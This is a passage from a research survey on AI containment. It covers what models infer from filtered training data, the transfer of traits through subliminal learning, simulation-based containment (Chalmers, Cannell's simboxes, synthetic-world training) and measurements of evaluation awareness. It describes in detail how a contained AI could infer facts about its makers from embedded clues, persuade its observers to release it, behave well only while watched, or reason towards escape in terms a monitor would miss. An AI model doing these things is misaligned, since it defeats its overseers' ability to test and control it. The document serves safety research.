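Newer models are not always better at this kind of inference. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a newer open model from Google. They trained it by adding adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and adjusting only those. With adapters on every layer, the model inferred almost nothing. With an adapter on one well-chosen layer, it did well on a function task and identified some of the cities. Whether a model makes such inferences therefore depends on details of its training, such as where the adapters are placed, as well as on the data.

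Wang and colleagues also hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo from pretraining, and that the new training finds a fixed adjustment that pushes the code name towards it. If this is right, a model can name only what it learned about in pretraining. A model whose pretraining data never mentioned Tokyo might learn to predict distances from the unnamed city, but it could not answer questions about what people eat there. This is a reason for filters to remove a whole subject, such as a particular laboratory, and not only the sentences that state a secret about it.

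The evidence is stronger for deduction, where a model combines facts it learned separately. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" without writing anything first has presumably combined her birth year with the list of winners internally. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on LessWrong, reports that recent models can combine two or three facts this way.

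A model can work out more from its training data if it reasons in writing before it answers. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) compared models that do this with models whose training data the researchers had expanded to spell out more of its implications. The models that reasoned were much better at deducing unstated facts that followed from several separate statements, but they still had trouble reversing a single statement, such as going from "A is B" to "B is A". A developer who tests a filtered model only on immediate answers may therefore underestimate what it could reconstruct by reasoning first.

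### What ordinary writing reveals about its author

Babcock and colleagues count personal information about the researchers as sensitive. A researcher might try to withhold it by deleting names and job titles from every message the AI receives. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues tested how much people reveal about themselves without stating it. They took 520 Reddit profiles, labelled by hand with the author's age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income, and asked a language model to infer these attributes from each profile's comments. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time.

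That average includes attributes with few possible values, such as sex, which are easier to guess. According to the survey, people can make the same inferences and the model is mainly faster, but that isn't reassuring for containment.

Here the model's evidence is all in the prompt, so the finding applies even to an AI whose training data contained nothing about its researchers. Staab and colleagues consider one defence, software that removes personal details from text. But they found that models pick up on subtle clues in language, and software that deletes the name of a town may well leave in the local slang. Spelling, working hours and the choice of examples would be just as hard to remove from a long series of instructions.

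Later work has examined data other than people's posts. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) tests whether the structured decisions of an AI system called Jev reveal personal attributes, and cites studies that recovered private information from AI agents' memories. An agent that keeps notes on its work across sessions could build a profile of its testers from messages that each reveal very little.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

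In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that appear unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They trained a "student", a copy of the same model without that instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They then asked the student for its favourite animal 100 times in each of 50 wordings.

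When the animal was a wolf, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers under the model's standard instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. A content filter would have found nothing about wolves to remove. Some of the signal may not be in any single reply. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in how often each number appeared. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another. A filter that judges documents one at a time cannot detect a pattern that exists only in the frequencies across thousands of them.

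Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. If a small change to the teacher's weights gave it a preference for wolves, that change also slightly alters the numbers it produces. A student with the same original weights can learn to produce those numbers by changing its weights in a similar direction, which also gives it the preference for wolves. A model that starts from different weights needs a different change to match the numbers, and that change may have nothing to do with wolves.

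Later experiments mostly support this condition, but with exceptions. Tang and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher with a preference, and comparison students on numbers from a teacher without it. They then counted how often a student's preference rose above that of every comparison student. When the teacher and student were the same small model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though one of those runs gained 61.1 points.

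Larger models show a similar difference. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student built from the same Qwen model as its teacher came to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no such transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter, and largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, though in a model about 40 times smaller. They also point to two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered prose. Prose can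 carry more meaning than numbers, so using an unrelated teacher and student is less of a safeguard when the teacher writes prose.

The traits in most of these experiments are preferences, such as a love of wolves, from which a model can learn nothing about its container. Skills are more relevant because a laboratory may have filtered one out on purpose. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer unrelated questions. After training on those answers, a student of the same model counted letters better than a comparison student at 26.6%, but far less accurately than the teacher. A student from another family scored 9.5%, no better than before.

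This could affect a laboratory that trains one model on another's answers, a common way to save money. If the laboratory filtered a skill out of a model's pretraining data and then used an unfiltered version of the same model to write the later training material, some of the skill might return. Using a teacher model that never had the skill avoids the problem, and using one from another model family probably reduces it.

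### Models trained only on old texts

Several groups have trained language models only on texts written before a certain year. These models are a natural test of filtering because their developers want to exclude all information about later events, and can easily check for it by asking the finished model about them. Historians hope to use such models to study how people once wrote and thought. Economists want models that can make forecasts without having been trained on the outcomes.

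The cutoffs vary widely. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918. It also surveys the Ranke-4B models, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and the ChronoGPT series, with a cutoff for each year from 1999 to 2024. One of the largest historical models, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, after using a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

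Even so, an earlier and smaller version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of the laws he signed. The full model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues write that later knowledge can get in through modern documents with the wrong date, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. They also found that software based on modern AI sometimes inserts modern facts when it turns scanned pages into text.

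Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced particular leaks to their source. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from the text, but the model still had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The cause was a date field in the library's catalogue, which gave the year of printing for a single book but could give the year the series began for a journal. A journal volume from the 1960s could therefore pass as a text from before 1913 if its series began early enough.

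To measure the leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 onwards. An answer passed the relaxed standard if it added correct information about the event that wasn't in the question. The strict standard also required the right year. The table gives the percentage of events for which talkie, TypewriterLM and three smaller models trained on nineteenth-century or older text gave a passing answer. The versions of talkie and TypewriterLM shown were further trained to answer questions.

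| Model | Cutoff | Events before cutoff, strict | Events before cutoff, relaxed | Events after cutoff, strict | Events after cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

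Talkie's relaxed figure after the cutoff corresponds to about nine of 1,025 events. This is a good result for the filter, because talkie could say something correct about more than half of the earlier events. The zeros for TimeCapsuleLLM mean very little, since it could hardly recall events from its own period either. A list of events also misses some kinds of leak, such as the modern social values that Luo and colleagues mention, which a model could pick up without being able to name any later event.

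Later training can also reintroduce modern influences. Developers usually use a stronger modern model to help teach a model to hold a conversation, and Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to chat with it. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour, and after the training the smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by restricting the example answers used to train TypewriterLM to words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

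These models have shown little ability to infer what came after their cutoff. Levine and colleagues measured the probability talkie assigned to the wording of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They suggest testing whether such models could arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or the photocopier. The nearest result so far is in computer programming. When given examples of programs in Python, a language from long after 1930, talkie and smaller models like it could solve some exercises. All their correct solutions were one line long or small changes to an example. In one, talkie turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

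This should not reassure us much, because historical models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and old texts do not imply the events of later decades in the way that a set of distances implies Paris. A very clever reader in 1930 could not have worked out who would be president in 1964, but might have worked out a good deal about a book's author, publisher and printing press from the book. Facts about an AI's makers and hardware are more like these facts about a book's origins.

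### Isolated facts and facts with many traces

A fact is harder to hide by filtering when many other facts point to it. Unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model, has the same problem. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticises earlier tests for checking whether a model can still state a deleted fact but not whether it can rebuild the fact from related knowledge. To prevent the model from rebuilding the fact, a developer has to find the premises that support it and decide which of them to remove as well.

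*GONE* (2026) gives an idea of how much a filter may have to remove. It tests whether a model can forget one fact while keeping others, so the others must not help the model recover the first. It uses only facts of an unrelated type that are more than three links away from the target in a network of connected facts. If the target is an award that someone won, the person's place of birth can stay, but a fact of the type "awarded in" cannot. If a similar rule were applied to training data and every fact led to ten new ones, clearing everything within three links would remove 1,110 other facts to hide one.

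Some facts are arbitrary, such as the password to a monitoring system, the exact level at which a tripwire goes off or the random code name of a test. A model can't work these out from other facts, so the main danger in training is a document that states them. A laboratory can nearly eliminate this danger by choosing the value at random after it has collected the training data, and then keeping it out of everything the model reads.

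The maker of the laboratory's chips is harder to hide. A filter can remove explicit statements of who it is, and in 2024 a model needed thousands of examples to identify a city that none of them named. But there are only a few chip makers, and a model that reasons in writing can weigh the remaining clues. A laboratory would be wise to filter such facts but plan its other barriers as though the AI had guessed them.

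A filter can't reliably hide from a model that people build and test AI systems, because almost any large collection of modern writing implies it many times over. The later facts that talkie picked up fit this pattern, since a world war appears in far more footnotes and misdated volumes than a minor treaty does. To keep such knowledge from an AI, developers would have to stop training it on human writing.

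## Medium containment: a virtual world or a formal domain as the AI's only experience

In medium containment, the AI learns only from a virtual world or a formal domain, so the developer doesn't have to filter human writing. The developer still has to work out what the domain reveals about the people who made it, but this means examining one artificial domain rather than billions of documents.

Medium containment requires the AI to be inside the domain from the start of its training. Developers often test a finished language model in a virtual environment, for example a made-up company with invented staff and emails. If the model does not recognise the test, its present situation is hidden from it, such as where it is running and who is watching, but it still knows about the outside world because it has already learned from human text what companies, laboratories and safety tests are. Such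 a test is therefore not medium containment as Babcock and colleagues used the term in 2017. Their example, DeepMind's Atari player, started with no knowledge of anything outside its games.

### Chalmers's argument for keeping information out

David Chalmers's 2010 argument gives reasons for this kind of isolation and reasons to expect that it will eventually fail. He had sounded more hopeful a year earlier. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, he thought the safest and most plausible way to create AI far beyond human intelligence was to simulate evolution in a virtual world that people had built and could monitor. By "singularity" he meant a rapid rise in intelligence as each generation of AI designs a better one. It would be leakproof if it happened in a virtual world from which nothing could escape.

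Chalmers argued in 2010 that even if designers have tried to give an AI good values, they will want to check those values before giving it free access to our world. An AI with a robot body could hurt people or compete with them for space and energy. In a virtual world, it can do as it likes without acting directly on ours, and its makers can watch it in many different settings. They can also write the laws of that world so that nothing the AI does there lets it leave. Chalmers contrasted this with the film *The Matrix*, in which a person can leave the simulation by taking a red pill.

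However, an AI that nobody observes is useless, and observing it lets information out. That information affects the observers, who can connect the AI to the internet or give it a body. They will probably want to do so one day, since many of the benefits they hope for depend on it. The AI could therefore escape by influencing the people watching, without finding a flaw in the laws of its world.

How well an AI can persuade its makers to release it depends on what it knows about them. An AI that can talk to its makers might promise to cure diseases or end poverty, and a superintelligence could work out which messages would succeed. Chalmers argues that even without conversation, an AI that has read human texts can model human psychology and behave in whatever way will make its observers release it. The makers must therefore also keep information from leaking in, which means not communicating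 with the AI or letting it learn about people.

The designers of a virtual world cannot keep all information out of it, because an intelligent inhabitant can draw conclusions from the design. Chalmers advises them to remove quirks and any hint that the world has a designer, but a superintelligence might find quirks they overlooked. In a footnote, he imagines the simulated world having an "unintelligent design" movement that looks for evidence of its creators' weaknesses. Even without evidence of designers, an AI could plan around the possibility that they exist.

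Chalmers concludes that a leakproof world is unattainable for a superintelligence: "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will." He is more optimistic about early systems, at around human level or somewhat above. If their makers avoid red pills and conversation, he thinks they can reasonably expect at least some time to observe the AI without giving it control over our world. He considers this approach almost certainly safer than building the AI with a physical body.

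The conclusion about early systems is easier to defend, because it requires only that they miss some clues. The conclusion about superintelligence depends on how much such a mind could do with very little information, which Chalmers assumes rather than demonstrates. Careful design cannot prevent an AI from planning for designers it has no evidence of, but it is not obvious how this would help it escape, since it would not know what those designers wanted or feared. It could more easily behave well in case somebody was watching, which would invalidate the test even if the AI stayed contained.

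In *The Singularity*, a later reply to critics, Chalmers wrote that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes. He was discussing whether superintelligent beings could safely run millions of simulated universes and collect statistics at the end. In a laboratory, too, an AI has much less opportunity to influence people who read only a few final scores than people who watch its whole life, but those who read only the scores also learn much less about it.

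### What different domains disclose

A board game reveals very little about the outside world. If an AI receives chess pieces as numbered symbols, it never sees the words "bishop" or "castle". The rules still show small signs of human origin. For example, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and fifty is a round number for people who count in tens. An AI that knows only chess could infer almost nothing from this.

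An Atari game reveals more, because it contains pictures. The AI sees simple drawings of vehicles, animals and people, usually with a score in ordinary digits, and some games display the publisher's name. The screen mixes its colours from red, green and blue light because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. DeepMind's program could not have inferred this fact about human eyes, but an AI that had somehow learned biology might.

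A theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, is the clearest case of what Babcock and colleagues call a computationally well-defined domain. Its rules fit in a short specification, and logic would presumably be the same whoever had written it down. The library of existing proofs is a bigger risk because it may name theorems after mathematicians and list each file's contributors. A developer can replace the names with numbers, but the selection of theorems will still show what interested the library's makers. Mathematics also includes the theory of computation, so an AI could learn in detail what a program is and might start to consider whether it is a program itself.

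A simulated landscape can omit any reference to computation, but it needs some version of space, gravity, weather and living things, which its designers will probably copy from Earth in simplified form. An invented civilisation adds language, history and books. The people who write these will base the characters' motives on those of people they know.

| Domain | What it discloses | What it can keep hidden | What a test in it can show |
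|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | A set of rules, with a few oddities | Nearly everything about people and machines | Planning under fixed rules |
| Atari game | Crude pictures of things on Earth; digits and some lettering | Human relationships; how computers work | Learning from images and rewards |
| Theorem prover | Logic, the idea of a program, the makers' mathematical interests | Human psychology; the makers' physical surroundings | Mathematical ability |
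| Simulated landscape | Simplified physics, plants and animals | Society, language and technology | Exploration and use of tools |
| Invented civilisation | Human motives, social life and ways of telling stories | Modern technology and actual history | Treatment of others and use of power |

The domains that reveal least about the outside world are also the least useful for judging an AI's values. A perfect record in a theorem prover is no evidence of how the AI would treat someone weaker than itself. To test that, developers have to give it other agents to interact with, and the behaviour of those agents reveals a good deal about whoever designed them.

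### Clues that designers leave behind

Most embedded clues come from choices that designers make out of habit, such as storing each number in a fixed amount of space. In early versions of the block-building game Minecraft, the land turned into strange walls about 12.5 million blocks from the centre because a number in the terrain generator had become too large for its storage. An explorer who reached the walls could conclude that something was calculating the landscape, and perhaps how many digits it used.

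Units can also reveal where the makers live. Software for building games often sets gravity to 9.81 metres per second squared by default, the acceleration of a falling object on Earth. An AI inside the game cannot see this number and can only compare a fall with other things in its world, such as the height of an adult or the length of a day. If the designers also copied those from Earth, the proportions will match Earth's.

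A language contains traces of its speakers' history. A character in a medieval fantasy might "let off steam" after an argument, though nobody in that world has built a steam engine. The phrase makes sense only if its author came from a world with steam engines. A writer who notices the phrase can remove it, but English has thousands of others like it, and people who invent languages usually borrow grammar and categories from the ones they speak.

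Simplified physics saves computing power but leaves gaps that a careful experimenter could find. Many simulations calculate only what somebody is looking at. In a crude version, a candle in an empty room might stay the same length until someone opened the door, then suddenly shorten. Two inhabitants with a clock could discover that what happens in their world depends on whether anyone is watching.

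The choice of goals may be the most informative clue, because it reveals what the makers want to find out. If every path to great power in a virtual world ended in a choice between keeping that power and saving other people, an inhabitant who noticed the pattern could guess that somebody cared which option it chose, and a test of character has to conceal this.

Designers can easily deal with some of these clues by drawing the strength of gravity and the length of the day at random, or by using larger number formats. But they cannot choose a language or a goal at random without losing the ability to understand the AI or to test what they meant to test. Clues also matter more to an AI that already knows something about the outside world. A language model that has read about Earth's gravity could recognise 9.81 immediately, while an AI raised in the simulation would have nothing to compare it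 with.

### Cannell's simboxes

Jake Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), a long post on LessWrong, sets out a detailed plan for raising AI in an invented civilisation. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a simulation sandbox. Before anyone releases an AI of a given design, Cannell wants to learn whether such an AI would use its power to help others. The agents grow up together in a simulated world where they must cooperate and compete to survive. Human judges score their conduct and can inspect their thoughts. Information generally flows only out of the simulation, so the agents do not know about the judges and cannot learn to please them.

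The simplest simbox would be a text adventure in which a language model describes the world and responds to what each agent types. A more complex one would resemble Minecraft, and the most advanced would be a realistic fantasy world with magic in place of technology. Magic would give the agents a hard system to master and test their inventiveness without teaching them about computers. It could also imitate particular technologies, for example with spells as destructive as nuclear weapons. In one version of the final test, an agent that has won enough magical power can sacrifice itself to bring all the others back to life, or it can rule the world permanently, in which case the others lose their lives.

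Cannell relies on ignorance to keep the agents inside. They would live at a pre-technological level and have no words for computation or simulation. He argues that even a brilliant mind depends on the knowledge around it. If Einstein had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and would more likely have been a farmer. Cannell accepts that an AI somewhat above human level that had absorbed much of the internet could be difficult to contain, and he advises against trying.

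The argument is convincing for agents of roughly human ability, since no ancient genius came close to building a computer. But Plato is an awkward example, because he described prisoners in a cave who take shadows on the wall for the real world. A person can therefore suspect that everything visible comes from something hidden without knowing about computers. An agent would still need some evidence of what lay outside to act on that suspicion.

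Cannell worries more about religion than about escape. If the agents come to believe that a god will reward good deeds after death, even the selfish ones have a reason to behave well, and the judges cannot tell them from the altruists. Many human cultures have developed such beliefs. Cannell would therefore have writers create philosophies for the agents in which nobody judges their kindness, and he takes some encouragement from Confucianism and the Greek philosophers. This is a version of the problem Chalmers raised about planning for the mere possibility of designers, since an agent can behave as if somebody were judging it without having any accurate clue about its real makers.

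A simbox would do little to hide human psychology. Cannell expects its agents to have minds much like ours, to live in roughly human bodies and to think of themselves as human in a broad sense. After growing up among others of the same kind, an agent would know a great deal about friendship, envy, bargaining and deceit, even without books on psychology. If it concluded that people were watching, it would already have a good idea of how to appeal to them. Restricting an AI to proving theorems, by contrast, can hide human nature from it completely, but not the idea of a computer.

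### Realism and the cost of simulation

Peter McCluskey's *Blog post review* (2022) is a sympathetic but doubtful response to the plan. McCluskey had been pessimistic about containing an AI whose aims are unknown, but Cannell's post persuaded him that he had undervalued testing in simulations. He is fairly confident that researchers could prevent an escape if that were their top priority, but becomes moderately worried when they start to trade it off against other goals.

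He sees the main trade-off as one between containment and realism. A village of simulated people may be enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but testing how an AI treats outsiders takes a larger society. An AI that sees few resources in its simulated world may also be less ambitious than it would be in ours. But if resources seem vast, the AI might try to build a computer the size of a planet, which the simulation could not support. The AI might then notice that its world was failing, unless the simulation shut down first.

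Cannell replied that nobody could build a computer in a simbox, because its physics would not allow one and the agents' minds would run separately from its matter. He also expected the landscape to need little computing, since video games already generate enormous worlds piece by piece as players reach them. Most of the computing would go into the agents. McCluskey admitted that he had missed the point about physics, but still doubted that a reasonably large population would take so little extra effort.

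The methods Cannell suggests for running a large population could create clues. He estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at normal speed or faster, but only if they shared most of their memories and skills. A hundred copies that pooled what they learned would seem to learn almost 100 times too quickly. Cannell would put each copy in a separate world so that the copies did not meet. Each agent would still gain skills faster than its own experience could explain, though it might think this normal if everyone around it did the same.

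McCluskey also considers the claim that an AI would recognise a simulation because nothing in it could explain where the AI came from, which seems far-fetched to him. People do not fully understand their own origins, and he does not think this is why some of them wonder whether they live in a simulation. A fantasy world could also include a magical account of how its inhabitants came to exist. His argument seems right for an AI of about human ability, but a much more capable one might ask why a world with such simple animals and so short a history contained minds as complex as its own.

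Another commenter thought the greatest expense would be education, because a simbox has to exclude most of the human writing that models normally learn from, and its inhabitants might need many simulated years to produce a culture worth learning from. Cannell answered that writers could supply the history and books, and that an agent would need only about 20 years of experience, which parallel copies could gather about a hundred times faster. He pointed to VPT, an OpenAI program that became expert at Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of play. But VPT learned mainly from videos of people playing, so it is weak evidence that an agent could become equally skilled without human examples.

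Cannell estimated that using simboxes would add one training run overall. A project could make all its design attempts in simboxes, then train the finished design once more in the real world. He assumed that advanced AI would come from training agents in games, as DeepMind had been doing, and told a commenter to forget about language models for the moment. But the leading systems of 2026 owe much of their ability to human text. To use simboxes, their developers would have to give up their main source of training data, which is a far greater sacrifice than one extra run.

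The books written for a simbox could also break containment. McCluskey asks how much fiction people with a security mindset would have to write to fill many rich worlds safely. Cannell expects language models to help, but these models are trained on text about computers and laboratories, and could reveal them in the books. The text adventure is the most exposed design because a language model answers the agents directly. If an agent asked the narrator an unusual question, the answer might include something that no inhabitant of its world could know.

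Cannell would filter out modern knowledge and anything that did not belong in the world's story. He does not aim to exclude all outside information, since that would rule out any simulation. Developers would therefore still need a content filter like the one used in light containment, but it would have far less text to check and clearer rules about what to remove. For example, a steam engine in a Bronze Age village is much easier to recognise as a mistake than a revealing sentence in a collection of web pages.

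### Training a language model on an invented world

*We Should Train Frontier AIs on a Synthetic World, Not Ours*, a 2026 LessWrong post by the user ZZZZZZ, proposed a version of medium containment for language models. Existing models would write texts describing a complete, consistent world as different from ours as a Dalí painting, and developers would train the next model on those texts instead of on human writing. For a real task, they would put the few facts the model needed in the prompt.

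The best argument for the proposal is that a model trained on the invented world would lack knowledge of laboratories, off switches and human operators. Developers now teach a model about these things first and then train it not to misuse what it has learned. If that second step fails, the model still has the knowledge. A model without an accurate picture of people would also have difficulty manipulating them gradually through many small, innocent-looking steps. Unlike Cannell's plan, this one keeps the current method of training on a huge quantity of text.

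An obvious objection is that an AI could infer the facts withheld from it, because facts are connected. A brilliant physicist who had learned everything except relativity would run into contradictions and eventually rediscover it. ZZZZZZ answers that this applies to our own world with a few facts missing, but a gap in an entirely different world need not point to anything in ours. This is a good answer, and it means medium containment improves on filtering, which leaves behind related facts from which a model can reconstruct a missing one.

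Medium containment works only if the invented world is as different from ours as it looks. ZZZZZZ acknowledges that text from a model trained on human writing may preserve the shape of human prose and other statistical traces, and that the scheme would fail if a later model reconstructed our world from them. The experiments on subliminal learning, in which a love of wolves passed from one model to another through lists of numbers, make this worry more concrete. But a preference is much simpler than knowledge of the real world, and no experiment of this kind has shown that a model can recover our world's history or physics from such traces.

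ZZZZZZ proposes that each generation of models look for these traces and remove them before training the next. Because the later models would never have learned about our world, they could not deliberately steer the text towards some goal in it, but they also could not tell which patterns came from it. They would have to remove every kind of suspicious pattern, even though the next model learns from patterns. A model that knew our world could choose more accurately which patterns to remove, but its rewriting might introduce new traces.

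The amount of text is another difficulty. Even the small models that O'Brien and colleagues used to test filtering needed hundreds of billions of tokens. Somebody would have to produce a similar amount of text about a single invented world, keep it consistent and revise it for every generation. ZZZZZZ expects the approach to be very expensive compared with cutting corners and does not think competing companies will adopt it on their own.

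The two proposals also differ on which ideas the AI should be able to form. Cannell would keep the idea of a simulation out of the agents' world so that they were less likely to suspect the truth. ZZZZZZ would let the model form such ideas, and use a second model to watch for them and stop the run. The reasoning is that a model without the concept could still reason its way towards escape, in terms that a monitor would not recognise. Which approach is better depends on how reliably a monitor can identify a model's thoughts. If it often misses them, leaving the concept available gives the model a useful idea with little benefit to the developers. Neither post reports an experiment that could settle the disagreement.

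Useful work would also reveal facts about the real world. Suppose a model that has experienced only the invented world has to repair a payroll program. The code alone shows that people work for employers, receive money every month and pay part of it to a government. A developer could rename the variables and disguise the task as a puzzle about the invented world, but someone would have to translate every task and answer this way. Without that translation, the model would learn about us from its work, even if each prompt contained only what the task required.

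## Whether current models notice that a test environment is a test

Nobody has built the virtual worlds that Cannell and ZZZZZZ propose, so we can't yet check what an AI raised in one would work out about its makers. The nearest evidence is from safety tests that put already trained language models in invented situations. If a model can tell it is in a test, the testers have left a clue in the environment. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

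Current models are good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. They remark unprompted that they are being tested anywhere from almost never to about half the time, depending on the test. The evidence on whether noticing a test changes their behaviour is mixed.

### Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts of language models at work from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. They asked nine leading models which were which, using a fixed set of five questions that had worked well and cheaply with GPT-4.1.

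The usual score for this task is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose a model answers five questions about each of six transcripts, and its rating for a transcript is the share of answers that call it a test. Three transcripts from tests get ratings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and three from real use get 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Of the nine possible pairs of one test and one real transcript, the test has the higher rating in all but the pair with 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

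A question that mentions tests may make a model suspect a test everywhere. If this raises all the ratings by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, because it depends only on their order.

Needham and colleagues found top scores of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Li and colleagues, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, then tested 12 mostly newer models on 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

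Part of models' apparent ability to recognize tests may come from reacting to writing style rather than to signs of a test. When six models rated how real one another's transcripts of real use looked, all six gave the highest ratings to those written by Claude Opus 4.5. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, although it should have made no difference. A model's score can therefore rise or fall depending on whose writing style appears in the real transcripts.

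Whether a model identifies a test also depends on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, one of them about fixing software. It almost never answered that someone was measuring its performance when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but it called the same transcripts tests more than 89% of the time when asked where they came from. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of useful work, but together they make it hard to say whether GPT-5.4 "knew" it was looking at a test.

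Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

### What gives a test away

Needham and colleagues identified clues in models' written reasoning that a task is a test, including rigid formatting, such as multiple-choice questions in formal language, and a memory of the benchmark itself. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses these categories and gives GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, as an example of a benchmark that models remember from training.

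*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on many kinds of material. Another model searched Qwen's reasoning for remarks that a prompt looked like a test question, or that someone was evaluating it. The table shows how often Qwen made each kind of remark.

| Material | Looks like a test question | Someone is evaluating it |
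|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge exam (MMLU) | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Questions that invite common mistakes (TruthfulQA) | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| Plainly harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| Harmful requests worded to get past a refusal (SG-Bench) | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| Invented workplaces where an AI could turn on its employer | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| Real conversations with a chatbot (WildChat) | 7.5% | 9.5% |

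Exam questions are recognizable as tests by their form, and harmful requests by their subject. The exam results are little help in judging how well people can hide clues, since nobody tried to disguise those questions. The invented workplaces are a better guide because they are supposed to look real. In them, Qwen stated that it was being evaluated, but only slightly more often than it did in real conversations. Some of its suspicion of real users is understandable, because people can use WildChat anonymously and many of them try to get a model to break its rules, as a tester would.

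More capable models also notice errors in the simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in an environment where other language models generated all the tool responses. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it, which are embedded clues in the strict sense.

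### How often models remark on it unprompted

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked after each interaction whether it had been in a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests, while the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only those remarks would have suggested that the newer model was much less likely to recognise a test.

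How often GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested depended heavily on the kind of test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra write that turn while another model imitated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, placed Astra in six invented situations designed to reveal deception or sabotage. The rate there was 41.1% at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at high effort.

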